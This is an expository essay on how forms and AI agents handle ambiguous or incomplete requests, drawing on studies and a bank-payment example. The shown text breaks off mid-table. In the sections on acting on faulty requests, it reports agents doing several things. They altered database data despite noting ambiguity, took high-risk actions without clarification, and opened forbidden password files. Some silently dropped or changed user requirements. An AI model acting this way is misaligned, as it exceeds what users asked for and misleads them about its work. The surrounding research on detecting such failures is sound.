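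- *vulnerability* (v) is the probability that the user doesn't try to correct a slip;
- *risk* (r) is the share of entries in which the final number differs from the target.

A user who corrects every slip should end up with the right number. On two common commercial number-entry designs, such users still entered some wrong numbers because of the way those designs handled decimal points. A design with no delete key, which made users clear the number and start again, was safer than either.

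The best results came from designs that also checked the number. One made users retype any number with a repeated digit, in case a key had bounced. Another rejected numbers that broke the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' rules for writing doses, and Thimbleby and colleagues recommend this as the safest design for general use. They also simulated a range check that refused any number more than five times too large or too small. The check used the intended number, which a real device doesn't have. A bank could compare a rent payment with last month's instead, which would catch £9,500 typed for £950, but not £590.

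These comparisons involved no real users, and a real person might work around a device that keeps rejecting numbers. But the designs ranked in the same order at every level of vulnerability, so the ranking doesn't depend on exactly how careful people are.

Range checks on real data produce many false alarms. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* (Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues, 2008) examines data entry from 6,446 paper questionnaires in a Greek health survey. The software flagged unlikely values, such as heights below 140 cm or above 195 cm, and staff compared each one with the original questionnaire. In the first batch, the software flagged 728 heights, of which 28 were wrong, so staff looked up 26 questionnaires for every mistake they found.

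Checking flagged ages still found mistakes more often than checking at random. Of the 416 flagged ages, 11 were wrong, compared with 1 of 800 in questionnaires that staff picked at random. Mistakes were also more common near the end of the sheet, around the 114th field, than near the start, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Only one person typed in the data, so the exact rates may not apply to anyone else, but the result suggests that each field a designer adds can make the later ones less reliable.

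Staff in Greece checked the flagged heights afterwards, so a false alarm meant a trip to the archive. If the software had rejected those entries instead of flagging them, it would have blocked 700 correct heights to stop 28 wrong ones.

### A block that worked and had to stop

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested what happens when a check blocks doctors' orders. Their trial, in 2006 and 2007, involved warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom considered this one of very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so the case for a strict rule was unusually strong.

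Penn Medicine, the university's health system, distinguishes three kinds of check. A soft stop shows a warning, and a hard stop prevents the order. The trial used the third kind, a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this block or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

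Orders for the pair set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of alerts in the group with the block and 13.5% in the other group. The hospital's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that it would be wrong to deny it to the other patients. The board stopped the trial early, after about six months, because four patients in the group with the block had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it, though none of them were harmed.

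The 57.2% measures how often doctors complied with the alert, not how well they prescribed. A doctor who agreed with the warning and a doctor who gave up on an urgently needed drug would both have counted as successes. The trial also didn't establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so we can't tell from it whether the block did more good than harm. It does show that a rule based on a real danger can still be wrong for a particular patient. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals still receive both drugs, which is the right treatment for some of them, such as certain people with HIV.

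The rule was unsound, in the sense used earlier for specifications, because it rejected some correct requests. Similarly, a bank that blocked every large payment to a new payee would stop some fraud, but it would also block a customer's deposit on a flat that was due that afternoon. Softer checks, including alerts that only require a response, leave the decision with the person but are easier to ignore.

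Strict matching also causes smaller problems that no ethics board would notice. In *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, a pharmacist describes a prescription for "Cindy Smith" that didn't match the pharmacy's record for "Cynthia Smith", so staff had to delete the details and search again by hand. A person would usually have suspected immediately that these were the same patient, though a cautious one would have checked the date of birth.

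### Why late errors usually cost more

If the software had refused an empty dose, the doctor who wrote the atenolol prescription that said only "BID" could have filled it in within seconds, since she knew the answer and nobody had acted on the prescription yet. At the pharmacy, a technician has to notice the gap and ring the practice, where somebody interrupts the doctor while the patient waits. If the pharmacy misses it too, the patient may take the wrong dose for weeks, and correcting the label can't undo the doses already taken. The later someone finds a mistake, the harder it is to reach the person who can correct it, and the more people have acted on it.

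Later checks also miss some errors. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* reports that some errors in electronic prescriptions got past pharmacists and reached patients. An early check is therefore useful even when a competent person will review the request later.

Whether a particular check is worth having depends on how these savings compare with its costs. As a rough rule, it pays for itself when

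p × d × (L − E) > t + w

where p is the share of requests with the error, d is the share of those errors that the check catches, L is the cost of an error found late, and E is the cost of the same error found early. On the other side, t is the time the check adds to every request, and w is the cost of wrongly stopping correct requests, averaged over all requests.

As a made-up example, suppose one payment in 100 would go to the wrong person and a check on the payee catches half of these. Getting the money back takes an hour, while fixing the payee on the screen takes 30 seconds. The check then saves about 18 seconds per payment on average, so it looks worthwhile if it takes 5 seconds. If it also stops one correct payment in 200 and each stop wastes 20 minutes, that adds about 6 seconds per payment, for a total of 11, which is still less than the 18 saved.

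Fixing a weather forecast request for the wrong city might take 30 seconds if the error is caught early and a minute if it is caught late. At the same error rate, the check would save an average of less than a fifth of a second per request, and answering almost any question would take longer than that.

An error found late adds little work if someone further along can fix it without going back to the start. The mail-order pharmacy in Zheng's study, for example, received directions from prescribers such as "1 po q day", which few patients would understand, and its staff rewrote the great majority of them. The researchers estimated that the typing took a median of less than seven seconds per prescription. Some pharmacies have since tried giving this job to a language model. For a pharmacist who knows the abbreviation, rewriting the directions may take less effort than training thousands of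 doctors to write differently. A pharmacist can't fix a missing dose this way, because knowing the abbreviations doesn't reveal what the doctor wanted.

Waiting can also produce a better answer, as with the rent payment whose date depends on when the customer's salary arrives.

Thimbleby and colleagues point out that an error need not cause harm if someone notices and repairs it fast enough. The time available depends on when the system acts, which may be well after the request. If the customer tells her bank's agent on Tuesday to pay Sam on Friday, and the agent picks Sam Reid, the plumber, she has three days to cancel the payment at almost no cost, provided her screen shows the full name. With an instant payment, she would have only seconds before the mistake became expensive.

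## Ambiguous, incomplete and mistaken requests

The third premise is that a free-form request reaches the agent without passing through a form's checks, and that the agent then fills any gaps without telling the person. The first part is true almost by definition. Several research groups tested the second part in 2026. But requests can be faulty in different ways, and an agent that handles one fault may fail on another.

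### Five faults in one payment

| Fault | What the customer says | What is wrong | What the payment form does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Pay Sam £950 on Friday" | "Sam" fits two saved payees | Makes her pick one |
| Missing information | "Pay Sam Ortiz on Friday" | There is no amount | Rejects the blank |
| Vagueness | "Pay Sam Ortiz a bit of the rent on Friday" | "A bit" has no definite size | Accepts only a number |
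| Contradiction | "Pay Sam Ortiz £950 on Friday the 12th" | The 12th is a Saturday | Has room for only one date |
| False presupposition | "Pay Sam Ortiz this month's rent, £950, on Friday" | Her lease ended in November | Accepts the payment |

The form deals with the first four faults. Its single date box makes her choose a day before she can continue, although it doesn't detect the contradiction. The form does nothing about the fifth, a false presupposition (something untrue that a request takes for granted). It has no field for the lease, so it would send £950 to a man who is no longer her landlord. An agent could do better here if it could read her messages, because it might find the letter ending the tenancy and mention it.

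The faults also need different remedies. If there are two Sams, the agent can ask the customer which one they mean. If the amount is missing, the agent has to ask an open question or look the figure up. If the lease has ended, the agent needs to tell the customer that the rent is no longer due, because asking about the payment's details won't help.

Real requests mix these types. In "Pay Sam the usual for the flat on Friday", "the usual" is ambiguous if the user has paid Sam both £950 and £980 before. If the user has never paid Sam, the amount is missing.

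### When a request is underspecified

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives a definition of underspecification that fits agents well. A request is underspecified when the request and the available context together don't determine which sequence of actions the person wants. If A(q, c) is the set of action sequences that fit both the request q and the context c, the set has one member when the request is fully specified and several when it is underspecified.

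The notation also distinguishes the other faults. "Friday the 12th" leaves the set empty because no payment can happen on a day that doesn't exist. The rent request after the end of the lease leaves exactly one sequence, which is the wrong one.

Ambiguity is a property of the words, while underspecification also depends on the context, so either can occur without the other. Suppose the customer opens a payment reminder from Sam Ortiz and types "Pay Sam £950 on Friday". Her sentence is ambiguous because "Sam" fits two payees, but the reminder shows which one she means, so the request is fully specified. "Pay Sam Ortiz December's rent on Friday" is unambiguous but underspecified. Each word has one plausible meaning, but the bank's records don't show whether the rent is £950 or £980. If the app also held her tenancy agreement, the same sentence would be fully specified. A program that examined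 only the sentence would therefore misjudge both requests.

She and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which an agent's action can depart from what the user wanted. An agent can choose the wrong tool, as when a user says to request $30 from Daniel and the agent sends Daniel $30. It can choose the right tool but give it the wrong values. Or it can pick one reading of an ambiguous request without justification. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests and the agent pays them, although the user might have wanted to reject them or just hear about them. The third premise is mainly about cases like this, where the request itself leaves out what the agent needs to know.

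Taken literally, the definition makes nearly every request underspecified. The bank's agent could fetch the list of payees before or after checking the balance, and it could pay at nine or at noon. A more useful version ignores the differences between two sequences if the person would be equally happy with either. But the agent can't directly observe her preferences, so it may not know whether a missing detail matters.

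People also leave gaps when they talk to each other. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research identifying underspecification as a common feature of human language.

### One description, two reasonable programs

Programmers describe what they want more carefully than bank customers do, but their descriptions also have gaps. *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives the example of a rate limiter, a program that stops any one client from overusing a service. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time up to a fixed capacity, and each request requires some of them. If the client has enough tokens, the program allows the request and deducts them. Otherwise it refuses the request and deducts nothing. With a capacity of 5 and a refill of one token a second, a client that uses 3 tokens from a full balance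 has 2 left, and three seconds later it has 5 again.

The description includes a typed interface, which specifies what kind of data the program takes and returns. The program takes a client, a time and a cost, and returns whether the request may proceed, how long to wait before trying again and how many tokens remain. But the description omits what should happen when the cost is zero, negative or larger than the capacity, so two programmers could follow it and handle these cases differently. One might treat them all as errors. The other might always return a decision, allowing requests with a zero or negative cost and refusing oversized ones with an infinite wait.

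Six AI agents then wrote the program from a similarly vague description, and each version ran on the same 22 events. All six accepted a request for zero tokens, though the intended rule was to reject it. Five accepted a request for −1 tokens, and in four of those versions the client's balance rose above its capacity. When a client with a capacity of 5 requested 10 tokens, five versions gave a finite wait time before retrying, although the balance could never reach 10.

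The agents mostly agreed with one another but were still wrong by the lecturer's intended rules. Agreement between several attempts is therefore weak evidence that a request was clear, which is a problem for methods that use agreement to measure a model's uncertainty. A structured interface can also have the same kind of gap as an English sentence. The interface in this example specified a number of tokens but had no rule requiring that number to be above zero, whereas the payment form has such a rule for pounds.

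UT Austin adds that a guess can become permanent. Once other programs rely on the waiting time the rate limiter returns, changing it will break them. Similarly, if the agent guesses that the rent is £950 this month and nobody objects, next month's payment history will contain one more £950 payment, which could make the guess look better supported than it was.

### Well-sourced answers to another question

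A test can expose a wrong guess in the rate limiter, but a long research report is harder to test. Deep research agents search the web and academic papers to write such reports, with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNDERSPEC-DR, a framework for finding out what these agents do when a question is incomplete.

They began with real use. For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu. If an answer fell short, they rewrote the question and submitted it again until they were satisfied. Wen and colleagues compared 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176:

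- 45% had lacked scope, such as a time period, a place or a population;
- 37% had lacked a precise technical term;
- 33% had lacked a preference, such as which criteria to compare or what format to use.

About a fifth lacked more than one of these. The participants shared only conversations in which the first answer had failed, so the figures describe what was missing from unsuccessful questions, not how often people's first questions are incomplete. Three participants also can't represent everyone who uses these agents.

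The team then used a language model to remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. To test whether the procedure produced realistic questions, they also ran it on the three researchers' own final questions. GPT-4o correctly distinguished the machine-made version from the researcher's original first question only 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, where guessing would give 50%.

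Three agents answered both the complete and the stripped questions. Another model scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. On ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks, the average scores out of 1 were:

| Agent | Complete question | Without preferences | Without scope | Without precise terms | Without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
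| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Each column covers only the questions that originally contained that kind of information, and just 27 stated a preference. On the other two benchmarks, removing everything lowered scores by roughly a quarter to a half.

Citation accuracy was much less affected. Wen and colleagues checked how often a cited document supported the claim attached to it, for the two agents that give explicit citations. With all three kinds of information missing, the share went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant.

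One question was about nebulised tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the question no longer mentioned tonsils, DR Tulu wrote largely about people coughing up blood, and the answer's score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A doctor who checked the references could find them sound even though the advice was for different patients.

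Like the payment to the wrong Sam, such an answer passes the checks and is still not what the person needed. A form with a required field for the patient's condition could have prevented this failure, because the doctor would have seen the blank box before the search began. A form would help less with missing terminology, because someone who doesn't know a name can't type it into a field, although she might recognise it in a list. In another example, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25 when the name of a fungus, *Duddingtonia flagrans*, was replaced with "a fungus".

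A low score on a stripped question doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performed badly, because the question is broader and a human librarian who took it at face value would lose marks too. A good librarian might notice the gap and ask about it, but the agents seldom asked. When all three kinds of information were missing, 48% to 93% of answers showed no sign that the agent had noticed, depending on the agent and the benchmark. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of cases, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%.

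Some answers identified the gap and stated an assumption before continuing. In three of four comparisons, these answers lost more marks than answers that didn't acknowledge a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents detected the more serious gaps and missed the milder ones, which would make stated assumptions look worse than they are. The scores also don't measure how easily a reader can correct a stated assumption. A doctor who reads "I have assumed you mean patients who are coughing up blood" can correct it at once, even though the report beneath is as far from what she wanted as it would be if the assumption were unstated.

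The agents' searches help explain the lower scores. Fewer of their search words came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything they had retrieved, which suggests that they relied on what they had learned in training. They also found more new documents but didn't use them more in later searches. Two of the three agents run on fairly small models, and the study left out commercial research products whose searches outsiders can't inspect, so the best current systems may notice more.

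### Acting on a faulty request

An agent that changes a database can do damage immediately, whereas a report on the wrong patients does no harm until someone uses it. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 tasks involving databases and operating systems and 150 involving online services. The models received each task first with a clear instruction and then in versions that each contained one of four faults. The last two columns give the average fall in the success rate, as a percentage of the rate with clear instructions, when the agents couldn't ask questions.

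| Fault | Example | Databases and operating systems | Online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | A question about silver medals follows a remark about technology shares | 44% | 18% |
| Premise | A question about films mentions a festival that doesn't exist | 41% | 34% |
| Parameter | A question about Brazil's goals in a match leaves out the date | 50% | 20% |
| Expression | "When the Method is decision" becomes "when deciding methods" | 46% | 13% |

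The categories come from theories of communication, so they don't exactly match the faults in the payment example. A parameter fault is usually missing information, a premise fault is a false presupposition, and an expression fault can be ambiguity or vagueness.

These falls should be interpreted with some caution. Bao and colleagues used a model to write the faulty instructions and told it to make them solvable only after clarification, so agents that couldn't ask were bound to do worse. Not all the examples meet that standard, since the silver medals question is complete without the remark about shares. On online services, a few models scored slightly higher with some of the faulty instructions than with the clear ones, so small differences there may mean little.

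On the database and operating-system tasks, agents faced with a false premise or a missing value went ahead with a high-risk action in about 70% of cases instead of getting clarification or declining. An agent may guess even when it notices the gap. In one run, a user told a DeepSeek model to update a column with a "sensible" value where rows were "adequately related". The model wrote "This is ambiguous" and then changed the data anyway, treating two rows as related because they listed the same number of games played. It had no way to ask the user in that run, but it could have left the data alone.

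Newer models have the same problem, but it is harder to see. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, each in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tool calls). Each of the 48 tasks came in a complete version and in versions with the goal, the context or the constraints missing or unclear. The evaluators checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints in the complete version.

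| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When a request left out the goal, agents usually didn't finish the work, which a person would notice. They finished as often as usual when it left out the constraints, but every finished task broke at least one rule. For example, an agent might set the right permissions on a folder but open a forbidden password file while doing so.

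The 4.7% isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because no agent can reliably obey a rule it hasn't been told, and the tests deliberately gave agents access to forbidden tools. But it does show that a finished task is little evidence that the agent followed the user's rules. Suppose the customer keeps her joint account for the mortgage and doesn't mention this when she asks her bank's agent to pay Sam. The agent could take the rent from that account and truthfully report that it has paid him. The "Pay from" field on the form would have made her choose an account.

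*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar pattern among agents that run software systems. Across different models, harmless but incomplete instructions led agents to act on the wrong target or do more than the user intended.

Whether the guesses are silent depends partly on the model. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 recent models on 86 everyday tasks, with another model playing the user. GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Models from Qwen and Google more often filled in missing information without asking or saying so, for example by writing a travel plan that assumes the traveller has a car. When requirements conflicted, GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative, while Qwen and especially Google models more often dropped or changed a requirement without making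 this clear. These were advice tasks, and a model that states its assumptions in a travel plan might not do so before a payment.

### When a guess is good enough

One objection is that most gaps, such as the missing hour of Friday's payment, are harmless because any reasonable way of filling them will do. Removing details from some of the research questions also did no harm. When "moderate-to-severe" was cut from a question about how the drug methotrexate treats eczema, DR Tulu still received full marks because its answer discussed severe cases anyway.

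*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines which gaps in prompts models fill correctly. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated half the requirements for a task and checked whether three models met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers counted as guessing it.

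Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, probably because most users want the same thing and training has made it a habit. They guessed only 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather when it matters. Forms handle conditional requirements with rules that link two fields. Prompt writers can easily forget such requirements too, because they don't apply to most requests.

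Models that guessed an unstated requirement correctly also sometimes stopped doing so after an update. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, its success rate dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to make its answers easy to skim if the prompt didn't request it. A validation rule stays the same until someone edits it, but an agent that a bank tested thoroughly in January could handle the same unstated requirement differently in March, even if nobody had changed the instructions.

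Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models miss more of them as the list grows. The models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3, a smaller model, met 79.7%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a prompt can reasonably leave out requirements a model meets by default, provided someone keeps checking that the model still meets them. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably better at guessing unstated requirements and following longer lists.

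The strongest evidence against the objection comes from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which removed information from long office tasks and ran agents on the altered tasks several times. The agents failed every run on 146 of the 233 altered tasks. On another 54, they succeeded in some runs but not others, so the outcome depended partly on luck. Only 15 of the alterations were harmless, with the agents filling the gap correctly in every run. The remaining 18 had produced different tasks that made sense on their own.

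The share of everyday gaps that are harmless may be higher than 6%, because Pu and colleagues wanted a difficult test and favoured details that seemed important and hard to guess. None of these studies drew a random sample of ordinary requests and counted the gaps that mattered, so the true share is unknown. It must also vary a great deal between requests as different as a birthday poem and a bank transfer.

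Even if most gaps in a request are harmless, an agent still has to work out which ones aren't. "Pay Sam the usual for the flat on Friday" leaves open the hour, the wording of the reference, the account, the payee and the amount. Almost any hour or reference would do, and perhaps any account with enough money in it. An agent that filled those three gaps sensibly but picked the wrong Sam would have handled most of the gaps correctly and still sent the rent to the wrong person.

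How a request leaves out a detail may affect whether an agent notices the gap. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could mislead agents more than deleting the detail, because agents often made a confident but wrong assumption about which file the user meant. Huang and colleagues found the opposite on their tasks. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. The two teams used different tasks and different ways of making requests unclear, so it remains an open question whether vague or missing details do more harm.

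The 18 tasks that the alterations turned into different tasks are the hardest for an agent to deal with. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", which becomes "Find me all users" when the age range is removed. The shorter request isn't ambiguous, vague or visibly incomplete, so nothing in it would prompt the agent to ask a question, and an agent that returns every user has done exactly what was asked. A search form with boxes for minimum and maximum age would at least have reminded the person to consider age.

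## Detecting that a request leaves something open

The payment form doesn't let the customer continue until she fills in every required field. When she types a sentence instead, the agent or the software around it has to check for missing or ambiguous details. It can compare the request with the tool's fields, generate several readings of the request and measure how much they differ, or use the model to estimate its own uncertainty.

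### Looking for empty fields

Form validation can take place later, between the customer's sentence and the tool call. For "Pay Sam Ortiz on Friday", the steps would be:

1. Choose the tool that the request needs, here `make_payment`.
2. Read the required fields from the tool's schema: payee, amount and date.
3. Look for each value in the request and in anything else the customer has supplied. This turns up a payee and a date.
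4. Take the fields that have values away from the required fields.

missing = {payee, amount, date} − {payee, date} = {amount}

The agent now has to deal with missing values before it writes the call. Ordinary code can compare the required parameters with the values supplied, but finding those values in the request takes a language model, which has to decide, for example, whether "the usual" counts as an amount. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of judgement. The model receives a request, a tool's schema and a list of required parameters, and must decide whether the request needs that tool but lacks those parameters.

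Some agents detect missing information even later. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent's first tool call fails because information is missing, and a component called the Clarifier then asks the user for it. But if the model has filled in £950 on its own, the call succeeds and the Clarifier never asks. A developer could guard against this by making the model quote the words or the record behind each value, and treating any value without a source as missing.

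Values can also end up in the wrong field. In a case from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a user asked for a summary of the threads on page 5 of a message board, and the model sent the 5 as `page_size`, a field the tool didn't have. The tool rejected the call. The model tried two other tools and then told the user the summary wasn't available. If the tool had accepted `page_size`, it would probably have returned the wrong threads.

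The check also misses anything the schema doesn't cover. The ten-line payment schema shown earlier has no field for the account, so an agent checking against it wouldn't notice that the customer hadn't chosen one. The check doesn't catch missing optional fields either. In a tool for finding users, the age limits would probably be optional, so "Find me all users" would pass even if the person had meant to give an age range.

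A field can have a value, such as "Sam", and still be ambiguous. A program can catch that case by searching the saved payees and stopping if it finds more than one Sam. Such a rule is harder to write for "the usual", which could mean the last payment, the most common one or the amount in the tenancy agreement.

### Comparing several readings

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different readings on different runs. An agent can make use of this by generating several readings, grouping those that mean the same thing, and calculating the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of uncertainty:

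H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of readings that fall in group i, and the entropy is in bits. It is 0 if every reading is the same and 1 if the readings split evenly between two groups.

Suppose the bank's agent reads "Pay Sam the usual for the flat on Friday" ten times, with these results:

| Reading | Times |
|---|---|
| Sam Ortiz, £950 | 6 |
| Sam Ortiz, £980 | 3 |
| Sam Reid, £950 | 1 |

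The entropy of the three groups is about 1.30 bits. The agent can also work it out for each field. Nine readings have Ortiz as the payee and one has Reid, while seven have £950 as the amount and three have £980:

- payee: −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits
- amount: −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits

Working field by field shows which field is uncertain, so the agent can ask about the amount instead of asking the customer to rephrase the whole request. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) has a similar aim for text without fields and uses the uncertainty it locates to guide clarification.

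Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean a more important ambiguity. A wrong amount would leave the rent off by £30, while a wrong payee would send all £950 to the plumber. Entropy measures how much the readings disagree, not the harm a wrong one would do, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether a question is worth asking.

The result also depends on how the agent groups the readings. If it counted differences in the hour of payment, it would find a lot of uncertainty that doesn't matter. Ten readings is also a small sample. If the model picks Reid a tenth of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that he won't appear in any of them.

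Readings can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the request. "Toss a coin for me" is perfectly clear, yet the answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and no question to the user would reduce it. A model that doesn't know who won an obscure race may also give a different name each time. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, therefore separate out the part that clarification would remove. In its simplest form, for a single model, the calculation is:

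specification uncertainty = H(answer) − average H(answer once the meaning is settled)

For the coin this is 1 − 1 = 0. For the payment, settling the meaning leaves only one right command, so all 1.30 bits come from the request. The full method also separates out uncertainty from the model's own shortcomings, which a better model would reduce.

The separation helps, but not enough to make detection reliable. Vashurin and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On 1,971 factual questions from AmbigQA, total entropy reached about 0.52, while specification uncertainty reached 0.60 to 0.67. On a second set, which paired 1,000 questions with damaged versions, specification uncertainty reached 0.77 to 0.79. Most of these tests used small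 models.

### Simulating the user's answers

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, look for ambiguity by having the model play both sides of a conversation. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has four steps:

1. The model reads the request and writes the clarifying question it would ask.
2. The model then plays the user and answers that question ten times.
3. A second, smaller model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
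4. A program calculates the entropy of the groups.

One of their examples is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model generates a clarifying question about whether the user means awards won or nominations. Four-fifths of the simulated answers are awards won and a fifth are nominations, which gives an entropy of about 0.72 bits. The method doesn't require the number of awards she won, so a model's ignorance of that number shouldn't be mistaken for ambiguity in the question.

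Zhang and Choi wanted to identify requests where a clarifying question would turn a wrong response into a right one, which is harder than spotting ambiguity. "She's from Boston" is ambiguous in principle, but hardly anyone means Boston, Georgia. They tested their method, INTENT-SIM, on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, using GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models. It had the best AUROC in four of the six combinations of task and model, but its scores ranged only from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.63.

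Even a weak signal can help an agent decide when to ask questions. In the best case, GPT-3 asked about 30% of the factual questions and gained 49% of the improvement it would have gained by asking about all of them, compared with 30% if it had chosen at random. But the entropy of GPT-3's ordinary answers worked just as well on this measure, so the simulated conversation added nothing there.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested INTENT-SIM with Qwen3-4B, a small newer model. With INTENT-SIM, the model correctly judged whether a request was underspecified 73.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the plain model and 71.0% for a prompt that had the model reason between its actions. They also tested CLAM, which has the model classify a request as ambiguous or clear and ask a clarifying question if it is ambiguous. On travel tasks, CLAM raised the agent's score from 26.7% to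 46.2%, while INTENT-SIM raised it only to 27.6%. But CLAM scored well below the plain agent on two other kinds of task in the same benchmark, so neither method was a safe general choice.

### When every reading is the same

If all ten readings had been "Sam Ortiz, £950", the entropy would have been zero, even though the payment history doesn't settle the amount. A model that always chooses the same reading looks certain whether or not it should be, as the six rate-limiter programs showed.

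A model can give consistent answers because it has information about only one possibility. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model with information about both films has a reason to check which one the user means, but a model with information about only the later film has nothing to choose between. The paper uses "world ambiguity" for the possibilities a question allows and "model ambiguity" for those that a particular model can recognise and answer.

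One study tested several methods for detecting model ambiguity, with models up to GPT-5.5. Most of the established methods, including INTENT-SIM, did little better than guessing. The study's own method, CircleClar, performed best overall. It has the model list every plausible answer and write a clearer version of the question for each one. The model then answers each clearer question several times, and CircleClar keeps only the answers that reliably come back. It can't recover a possibility the model never lists, and it can keep a false answer if the model repeats it consistently.

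One of their simpler comparisons suggests that asking a strong model to list all the plausible answers can work better than sampling its answer repeatedly. They measured how well a model could recover the full set of answers it knew, using F1, a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. On a carefully checked set of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 68 when they asked it once for a list and 62 when they sampled its answer 50 times. Qwen3-4B did better with sampling, scoring 33 against 23 for the list. A strong model may therefore answer from the same reading every time but still be able to list the others when prompted.

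A bank's agent can look up the payees instead of relying on what the model learned in training. But if its search for "Sam" returns only the most recent payee, it will miss the ambiguity, just as a model with information about only one film does, and sampling more readings won't turn up Sam Reid.

### Having the model report its doubts

Sampling ten readings at every step of a long task is slow and expensive. Other methods examine a model's internals instead. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions some that detect the wrong choice of tool before the call runs. Companies that rent a model from a commercial provider usually can't examine its internals. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that their only remaining practical option is to have the model write down how unsure it is.

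A single confidence score mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure because the job is hard, such as picking one product from hundreds of similar ones, or because the user said "find me a shirt" and gave no colour or size. Only the second calls for a question to the user. Matsnev therefore has the model give two numbers at each step:

- *Request uncertainty* is 0 if the request settles every detail that matters, 0.5 if it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.
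- *Action confidence* is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that its next action will move the task forward.

Before it chooses an action, the model must score its request uncertainty, and if the score is 0.5 or more, it must ask for clarification. "Pay Sam the usual" should score at least 0.5, while "Pay Sam Ortiz £950 on Friday" should score 0, even if the bank's payment system is failing and the model has little confidence that the payment will go through.

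Matsnev tested this on online shopping and on simulated household chores, after removing details from half the tasks. "Find a black leather bag", for instance, would lose "black" and "leather". Five models each attempted 100 tasks of each kind. Splitting the score in two improved detection in nine of the ten comparisons with a single confidence score. Averaged over the models, F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.46 for shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 for chores. The models still differed widely:

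| Model | Shopping: incomplete requests it asked about | Shopping: share of its questions that were needed | Chores: incomplete requests it asked about | Chores: share of its questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
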